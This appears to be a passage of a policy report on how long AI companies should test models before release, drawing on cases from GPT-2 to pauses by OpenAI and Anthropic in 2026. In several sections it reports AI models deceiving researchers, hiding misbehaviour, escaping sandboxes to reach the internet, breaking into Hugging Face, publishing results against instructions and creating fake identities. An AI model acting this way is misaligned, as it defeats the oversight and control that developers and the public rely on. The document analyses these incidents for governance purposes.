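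Short testing windows have already left the public with less information. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Some outside testers may get no time at all. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company.

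A long gap before release does not guarantee a thorough test either. For its published summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used an early version of the model and some information from Anthropic. The summary was based on what METR had observed by 23 September, 47 days before it came out. METR referred readers to its separate study of Anthropic's AI research for conclusions based on much more internal information.

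### Time without access

More time will not help testers find a fault in a part of the system they cannot see. METR made a version of this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, but it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to hide it. METR wrote that ordinary tests before release cannot show whether such models have improved or are hiding their misbehaviour, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

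OpenAI's new programme for outside assessors was meant to provide such access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's control over them. The agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work.

The programme already seems narrower than its announcement suggested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in December that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training".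 OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to answer its main question even though it has far more time than most outside testers.

### Measuring the value of another month

Companies could replace the guesses about *m* with data by recording the day testers found each serious fault and any faults found only after release. If most discoveries came in the first week and almost none in the fourth, a fifth week would probably add little. If testers were still finding serious faults when the company released the model, testing ended too early.

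A company could also keep the same testers working on a model for three months after its release. This would show what a longer test would have caught, without delaying the release. Or it could plant known faults in a model and measure how long testers take to find them, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

Two teams testing separately would give another estimate of how many faults remain. If each finds 20 faults and 10 are the same, each has found half of the other's faults. This suggests that each finds about half of all faults, so there are about 40 in total. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the same difficult faults.

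## What is the case for releasing sooner?

Customers sometimes find a fault within days that testers have missed for weeks. OpenAI argues that a company should release models early and in steps, so that real use reveals their faults while the models are still too weak to do great harm. It calls this iterative deployment. Other defenders of early release argue that delay deprives people of benefits such as faster medical research or better protection against hackers.

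### OpenAI's argument

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing AI systems sooner, so that the world would not have just "one shot to get it right" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI thought it could not plan for safety without learning from weaker systems running in the real world.

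In an invented example, a model has a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the company releases the model to 1% of its users, and they hold a million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day. Releasing it to everyone would produce about 1,000 cases a day but teach the company little more, so the example supports a small early release much better than a large one.

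OpenAI also argued that society needs time to adapt. If AI improves gradually, people can try it and governments can write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

Long gaps between releases make each step in ability bigger. Suppose a company's best model gains one point a month on some scale of ability. If the company waits a year between releases instead of a month, the public has to adjust to twelve points at once instead of one. This happens only if the company keeps training better models while it waits.

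OpenAI suggested in a footnote that even a halt in training could lead to a jump later, because of what it called a "compute overhang". Chips would keep getting better and more plentiful during a halt, so developers could train a much larger model as soon as they resumed. This is plausible, but AI companies are among the biggest buyers of those chips, and manufacturers would presumably make fewer if those companies stopped training.

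In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* put the argument more strongly. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He thought some of OpenAI's systems might instead differ greatly from their predecessors. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's document strong, given its assumptions, but disagreed with several of them.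 OpenAI conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI has never argued for releasing everything. In 2023 it expected to change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 it said that it might restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) added in April that there may be periods when AI developers and governments have to solve serious safety problems together before OpenAI goes further. OpenAI's newest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared on 30 November and gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. OpenAI does not specify in any of these statements how much risk would be too much.

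### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI developed its approach after releasing an early model, GPT-2, in stages as a precaution. It announced the model, which could write several coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

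*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as an attempt to allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI used the time to have four outside institutions study the model. Researchers at Cornell University, for instance, examined how easily its writing could mislead people, and a team at the University of Texas studied how to detect it. In May 2019, OpenAI also published samples of text from all four versions of the model so that others could train software to recognise its writing.

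OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The people in these discussions showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believe that press coverage of the announcement prompted the discussions. If so, the warning briefly drew attention to the danger. The researchers could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

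Holding GPT-2 back also became less useful as others caught up. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2, but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers.

Many academics thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Some suspected a publicity stunt, because it had withheld the full model from researchers but let selected journalists try a demonstration. OpenAI now largely agrees that it worried too much. In its 2025 document, it attributed its caution to the old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, and in 2026 Altman said the fear was misplaced, "obviously in retrospect".

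Miles Brundage, who helped decide how to release GPT-2 and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. In posts quoted in Nolan's article, he said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, a practice the company now calls iterative deployment. The 2019 report supports him, because it attributes the delay to fears of fake news, impersonation and abuse.

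Brundage's larger concern was the burden of proof. If a company treats GPT-2 as a lesson in needless worry, its safety staff may need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone listens to them. Without that evidence, he worried, the company would "just keep shipping".

GPT-2's release is weak evidence against later warnings. OpenAI had said that the model might be misused, which is compatible with nothing going wrong. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's staff are good judges, whose warnings come true 10% of the time, or alarmists, whose warnings come true 1% of the time. After one harmless release, the chance that they are alarmists rises only from 50% to 52%. After ten, it would be 72%. Someone who wants to dismiss researchers' warnings therefore needs a long record of false alarms, and must also count the warnings that proved right.

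The warning may also have come too early, since later models are much more useful for the kinds of misuse OpenAI feared. GPT-2 shows that researchers can overestimate the harm people will do with a model, but it is very weak evidence on whether a far more capable model is safe to release when tests have already shown that it can hack well-protected systems.

### LaMDA, the model whose builders wanted it out

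Sometimes the people who build a language model are the ones pushing to release it. At Google, the engineer Daniel De Freitas led work on a chatbot called Meena, which the company described publicly in 2020. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models, joined the effort, and the chatbot developed into LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that the two had pressed Google to let outsiders use the technology and add it to the company's voice assistant. Executives repeatedly refused, saying at least once that it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

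Google demonstrated LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021 but did not let the public use it. De Freitas and Shazeer left that year and founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbot in September 2022. After ChatGPT came out two months later, Google employees asked their leaders whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup if its chatbot gave people wrong information.

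Google's caution also suited its business. The company earned most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have led people to search less. Commercial interests can therefore favour delay, at least for a company with a profitable older product to protect. Once ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, the company had a commercial reason to move quickly, and it released Bard within four months.

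De Freitas and Shazeer knew what LaMDA could do, but they were also proud of it and could advance their careers with it. A builder's enthusiasm is no better as evidence that a model is safe than a builder's unease is as evidence that it is dangerous. Google's refusal to release LaMDA did not keep such chatbots from the public for long, because the two left and built one elsewhere.

The executives had some reason for concern. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that the service had contributed to her teenage son's death by suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on the allegation. Character.AI's product, in which people talk to invented characters, was also quite different from what Google might have released.

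### What people lose by waiting

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a personal reason for moving quickly. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

If AI leads to a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, having it one month earlier saves 50,000 lives. Holding back one model for a month would normally delay a cure by less than a month, because scientists still have the previous model, the company can give selected laboratories the new one, and drug trials would take most of their usual time. The harm from the delay could be anything from trivial to enormous, depending on how much better the new model is for the people who cannot yet use it, which is very hard to estimate.

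Amodei also fears that if careful companies do not build AI, authoritarian governments will. This is a better argument for staying near the front of AI development than for hurrying a particular release. A company that delays a release by three weeks may lose customers to a rival, but it still has the model and can keep using it for research.

Early release could also help people defend themselves. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026), but added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives those who protect computer systems an advantage that may not last. If attackers will soon have equally good models, delaying release gives defenders less time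 to find and repair flaws.

However, companies can give defenders a model before the public gets it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that it could be assessed, and launched it publicly on 9 July. A similar preview could give banks and hospitals a head start on attackers, who would get the model on the same day if it were released to everyone at once.

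Finally, delay can keep some safety researchers from studying the most capable models. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Its own researchers can study those models without a release, but university researchers usually cannot, and they may notice things that employees overlook or would rather not publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said in September that the company's shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

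### Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks this "made little sense" because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

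A delay helps researchers more now than it would have earlier, because a month's delay today gives them another month with models that show the dangerous behaviour. If an earlier pause had moved every later development back by six months, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would have attacked in January 2027. The first capable agents would also have appeared six months later, so researchers would have had no more time to study such agents before the attack. They might have had less if better chips had let developers catch up after the pause.

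But people other than alignment researchers also need time. Governments could have used six months to write laws, and companies could have used them to build better monitoring. OpenAI did not need a 2026 model to learn that it should isolate its tests properly or tell on-call staff when to stop them. Amodei wants pacing partly to give society time to deliberate about AI, which it could have started doing in 2023.

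The comparison with bacteria also underrates the older models. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured sycophancy in language models in 2022, more than two years before OpenAI released its flattering update. Researchers could study at least some of the later problems in weaker models.

Amodei also had a commercial interest in the answer, since Anthropic launched its first Claude model in the same month as the letter. The argument is still partly right, because the value of extra time depends on having something to do with it. The same applies to delaying a single release, so a safety team that can name the tests it would run next month has a much stronger case than one that only asks for more time.

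### Harm to people who never agreed to the test

The main objection to learning from real use is that somebody has to be harmed, or nearly harmed, first. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and told Nolan that no other industry would be allowed to do it. He exaggerates, since software companies release unfinished products all the time, but drug makers have to start with small groups of volunteers who know the risks. Most people who received OpenAI's flattering update did not know that the company had changed the model.

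A company can partly answer the objection by asking for volunteers and telling them what might go wrong. This does not protect people who never use the model, such as patients at a hospital that somebody hacks with the model's help.

Some releases also cannot be reversed. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update in about a day because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can keep using the model. Stability AI, which makes image generators, planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, letting people use it on hosted computers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the first stage began, whereas serious research into a model's social effects generally takes weeks,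 months or years.

Releasing in steps can make rivals hurry. OpenAI wanted society to adapt gradually, but ChatGPT alarmed Google into releasing Bard, and the two companies have competed since. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. It now puts more weight on the benefits of competition, which it says "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Even if each release is a small step, society has less time to adapt if it makes every company take the next step sooner.

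The case for early release is therefore strong for some risks and very weak for others:

| Risk | What a company learns from release | Can it undo the harm? | Best approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or useless answers | A lot, within days | Usually | Release early |
| Flattery and emotional dependence | Less, because users may enjoy it | Not for those worst affected | Start with informed volunteers |
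| Help with hacking | Something, though attackers hide what they do | Partly, if defenders can repair the flaws | Give defenders access first |
| Help with biological weapons | Very little before a disaster | No | Wait for strong safeguards |
| Misuse of published weights | Little, because people run the model privately | No, the company cannot recall them | Test fully before publishing |

Early release works best when failures are common, mild and easy to notice. It works worst when a single failure could kill thousands of people, because a company learns almost nothing about that risk from a few months without harm and might not get clear evidence of it until the failure happens.

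When a limited release is the right approach, it matters who chooses the first users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Researchers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the company would exclude them from the next early release.

### Models that never leave the company

Most of OpenAI's argument assumes that the public will eventually get the model, but companies may never release some of the models they use internally.

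Employees can still find faults in an unreleased model by using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions and behaved in other unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened its monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

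This is good evidence that using a model reveals its faults, and that a company can learn about them without a public release. It is less reassuring about whether the company can contain the model. In one case, the model published its results outside the company after OpenAI had told it to share them only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew them and nobody was hurt, but outsiders had already copied the method. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the day before it revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

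The benefits to everyone else are harder to preserve. Patients could still gain from a drug that an unreleased model helped to discover, but society cannot adapt to a model it does not know about. If a company's internal models improve every month while its public ones stay the same, people may think progress has slowed when the gap between the two is growing. They would then face the large jump that iterative deployment is meant to prevent, either when the company releases a newer model or when a rival does.

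A company can narrow the gap by publishing information about a model instead of the model itself. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Governments can learn something from such a figure about how fast AI research is accelerating, and publishing it doesn't give hackers a new tool. But the public still has to trust the company's own measurements unless outside assessors have enough access to check them.

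## When have companies held a model back, and what did it cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held models back for safety reasons, sometimes while a rival kept releasing its own. The cases differ in what the company stopped. Stopping training delays everything that depends on the new model, including the company's own research, while a company that only postpones a release can keep using the model internally.

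| Date | Company | What it held back | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic | Release of the first Claude | About a year | To use it for safety research first |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos models, from the general public | Still in force in November | Danger of misuse, especially for hacking |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Abilities were outrunning safety work |
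| August 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Until 3 September | Possible "Critical" hacking ability |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent had reached the internet |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | It deceived researchers and exceeded its tasks |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |
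| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | To let safeguards catch up |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | To limit how fast AI speeds up AI research |

### The Claude that Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that month, says the company chose to use the model for safety research first. It was also wary of speeding up AI progress by demonstrating abilities beyond what the public had seen. Anthropic released Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

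That gap narrowed largely because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic's researchers had most of a year with a capable model, but the company's decision to hold it back did not prevent a race.

It is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost by delaying Claude. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figure there. Claude might have become the best-known chatbot instead of ChatGPT if it had come out first, but an early release would not have guaranteed that. Character.AI released its chatbot two months before ChatGPT and did not become the market leader.

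Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and sometimes does not. At other times, he thinks, circumstances leave it little choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see. The 2022 delay is one of the better examples of voluntary restraint, since no accident or regulator prompted it. It was also easier than a similar delay would be now, because Anthropic did not yet have many customers who could leave for a rival.

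### Mythos for selected customers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave access to selected organisations that run or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had comparable models.

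The public waited about two months for a model of this kind. In June, Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 to everyone and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected users. It was still splitting its strongest models this way when it released version 5.2 in November.

This kind of restraint costs a company relatively little, because it can sell both versions. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, so the restriction did not stop it from growing fast. It lost some sales because some customers wanted the unfiltered model, and some goodwill when the filters blocked harmless requests, but nobody has published an estimate of either loss.

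Choosing customers carefully reduces deliberate misuse but does less to prevent a model from misbehaving on its own. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts mean little as a comparison unless we know how much the institute tested each model. Even a trustworthy customer could suffer or cause such an accident.

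### OpenAI's August pause and the delay to Astra

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had to pause model training, according to Altman's remarks in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following month, it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, so it slowed the release, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning.

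Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also told the technology writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company was therefore worried both that people could use Astra to attack computer systems and that its unreleased models did not always behave as intended.

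OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing the pause. By then it had confirmed that the model was at the "Critical" level and had used the time to prepare safeguards. During the pause, on 28 August, it also began training a significantly more powerful model.

Anthropic did not join in at first. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Later, after its own models had broken out of test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

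Pausing may have helped OpenAI keep some of its researchers. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If Freedman is right, competition can also push a company to wait, because its rivals are trying to hire the same researchers.

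### Eleven days without training

The September pause began with a much smaller escape than the one in July. On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's address. It used this gap to reach a public chatbot.

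IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company stopped the training run in which the model had reached the internet. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and red-teamers had attacked the system again. The pause ended on 1 October.

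OpenAI's monitoring worked better in September than in July. According to Beijing Business Today, it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI began stopping its tests only about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face. The September escape was also less serious, which makes it more impressive that OpenAI stopped so much work in response.

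ChatGPT and the programming interface kept running, so customers lost nothing immediately. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task, so it gave up at least some of the computing it had already paid for. It has not said how much. Anthropic released two new models that month, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

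OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at doing tasks without human help. OpenAI dropped the plan in late September, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). During internal testing, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and done things outside the tasks it had been given.

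OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is the clearest known case of a company giving up a planned product because of how it behaved in tests. The company had spent money on the model and expected it to be better than the one already on sale. The test results changed OpenAI's plans only weeks before the expected release, although critics of the GPT-4o launch had feared that such results came too late to do so.

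However, OpenAI had other products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the news came out, and it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so customers waited only weeks for a newer Astra.

The financial cost of withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is uncertain. OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was $50 billion, 20% below what the company had hoped for, a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month. If Astra would have sold well, withholding it caused some of that shortfall. But the weak debut of GPT-6.2 seems to have mattered more, and a model that deceived its users might have driven customers away. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

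### Anthropic's announcements of restraint

Amodei published two essays on slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

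The essay proposed placing outside evaluators within each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators but did not promise to delay any model.

The second essay, on 30 November, did announce delays. Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei writes that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

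Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models but kept selling its existing ones, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Fable 5.2 was three weeks old, so customers had little reason to leave at once. The larger immediate loss was staff time. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

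Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price of $83, so a rise of $14.57 added roughly $260 billion to its value. Not all of this can be credited to the delay, because Nolan reports that people in the industry had spent the weekend spreading rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have excited investors. But the announcement did not cause the sell-off that an executive might have feared.

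### How much time the delays buy

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

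The group used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to project when dangerous capabilities would arrive with and without the delay. The delay changes those dates little because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. In an invented example, a training run takes 90 days and researchers' methods improve every day. A run that starts six weeks late finishes six weeks late, but it uses methods that have had six more weeks of improvement. When it finishes, the company may be almost as far along as it would have been without the delay.

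Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate is also the middle of a wide range and depends on hard-to-check assumptions about how much AI accelerates research.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could have a larger effect because it applies to every model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the policy as AI took over more of its research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

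Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated a similar delay of 37 days for superintelligence. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep working with their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes to require by law would add only about four months, much less than the "extra year or two" he hopes pacing will gain.

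In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he revised that to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of greatest danger, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each of them.

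These calculations measure only how long the danger is postponed. Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment work, and if its engineers fix a flaw that could have let someone steal the model, the benefit may be much greater than that of a three-day delay alone. A longer delay without such improvements would be worth less. Lifland's group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, so it is judging Anthropic by a demanding standard, but it still called the essay a step in the right direction.

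### Restraint as self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The proposals would require every company to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already had, when Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in the company's way.

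In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its original promise to pause development if safeguards were not ready, according to Axios.

Amodei had answered the general charge in the essay that Karpf was criticising. He wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators, and had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". Axios cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted him to tone down his warnings, which suggests they did not think the warnings were good for business.

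Karpf wrote before the November delays, which are harder to explain as self-interest. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would not need to move more than 100 of its own model builders to other work. But when it made the announcement, 11 days after the share sale, Anthropic already had its $81 billion and needed to repair its reputation. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of the listing.

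Outsiders also cannot tell how much the delay changed what Anthropic did. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a blatant deception. The chance of exposure is some protection, but it would be better if Anthropic's internal evaluators could publish the original training schedule and how the company used the computing power it had reserved.

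Delaying a model's release can make people safer even if the company does it for selfish reasons. But such a delay is less dependable, because the company may end it once it no longer benefits.

### Can a company wait while its rivals continue?

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that one company pausing alone would only change who led the field, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). It thought a credible slowdown would need several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance. Five months later, Anthropic delayed a model without any such agreement.

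The two positions are compatible if six weeks is too short to lose the lead. Amodei's own comparison suggests that it is, since the leading American companies are often a few months apart. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model of a race, a leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead, and both companies' 2026 delays fit that pattern. The delays lasted days or weeks, and neither company stopped selling the models it had already released.

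Companies can therefore hold a model back despite competition, though competition seems to keep the delays short. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but soon had another Astra to sell. The restrictions on Mythos have lasted longer, but Anthropic has lost less from them than it would have by withholding the model from everyone. The only long delay to a whole model was in 2022, before there was a large market for chatbots, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime.

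Most of the 2026 delays also followed a shock. OpenAI acted after a break-in, an escape or an alarming test result. Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's November delay, but he had cited the Hugging Face attack in September as a reason for slowing down. Waiting only after an accident does not protect against the first one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about the August pause. She argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether companies take enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety.

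Neither company has yet had to choose between meeting that standard and keeping up with competitors. OpenAI lost time to safety problems in the same autumn that Anthropic delayed its training run, so each company's delay did less to put it behind the other. Anthropic may face a harder choice in January if its security work is unfinished and OpenAI has released a better model.

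## What can stop a release when researchers object?

OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2026 because their executives chose to. A researcher who objects to a release executives want has few ways to stop it. Reviewers inside the companies mostly give advice, and companies in the United States do not need government approval to release a language model.

| Possible brake | Who controls it | Can it block a release? | Has it done so? |
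|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety board | Microsoft and OpenAI | Supposedly, but Microsoft reportedly went around it | No known case |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Members whom OpenAI's leadership appoints | No, it advises | Unknown |
| OpenAI's board | The directors | Yes, it can reverse a decision | No known case |
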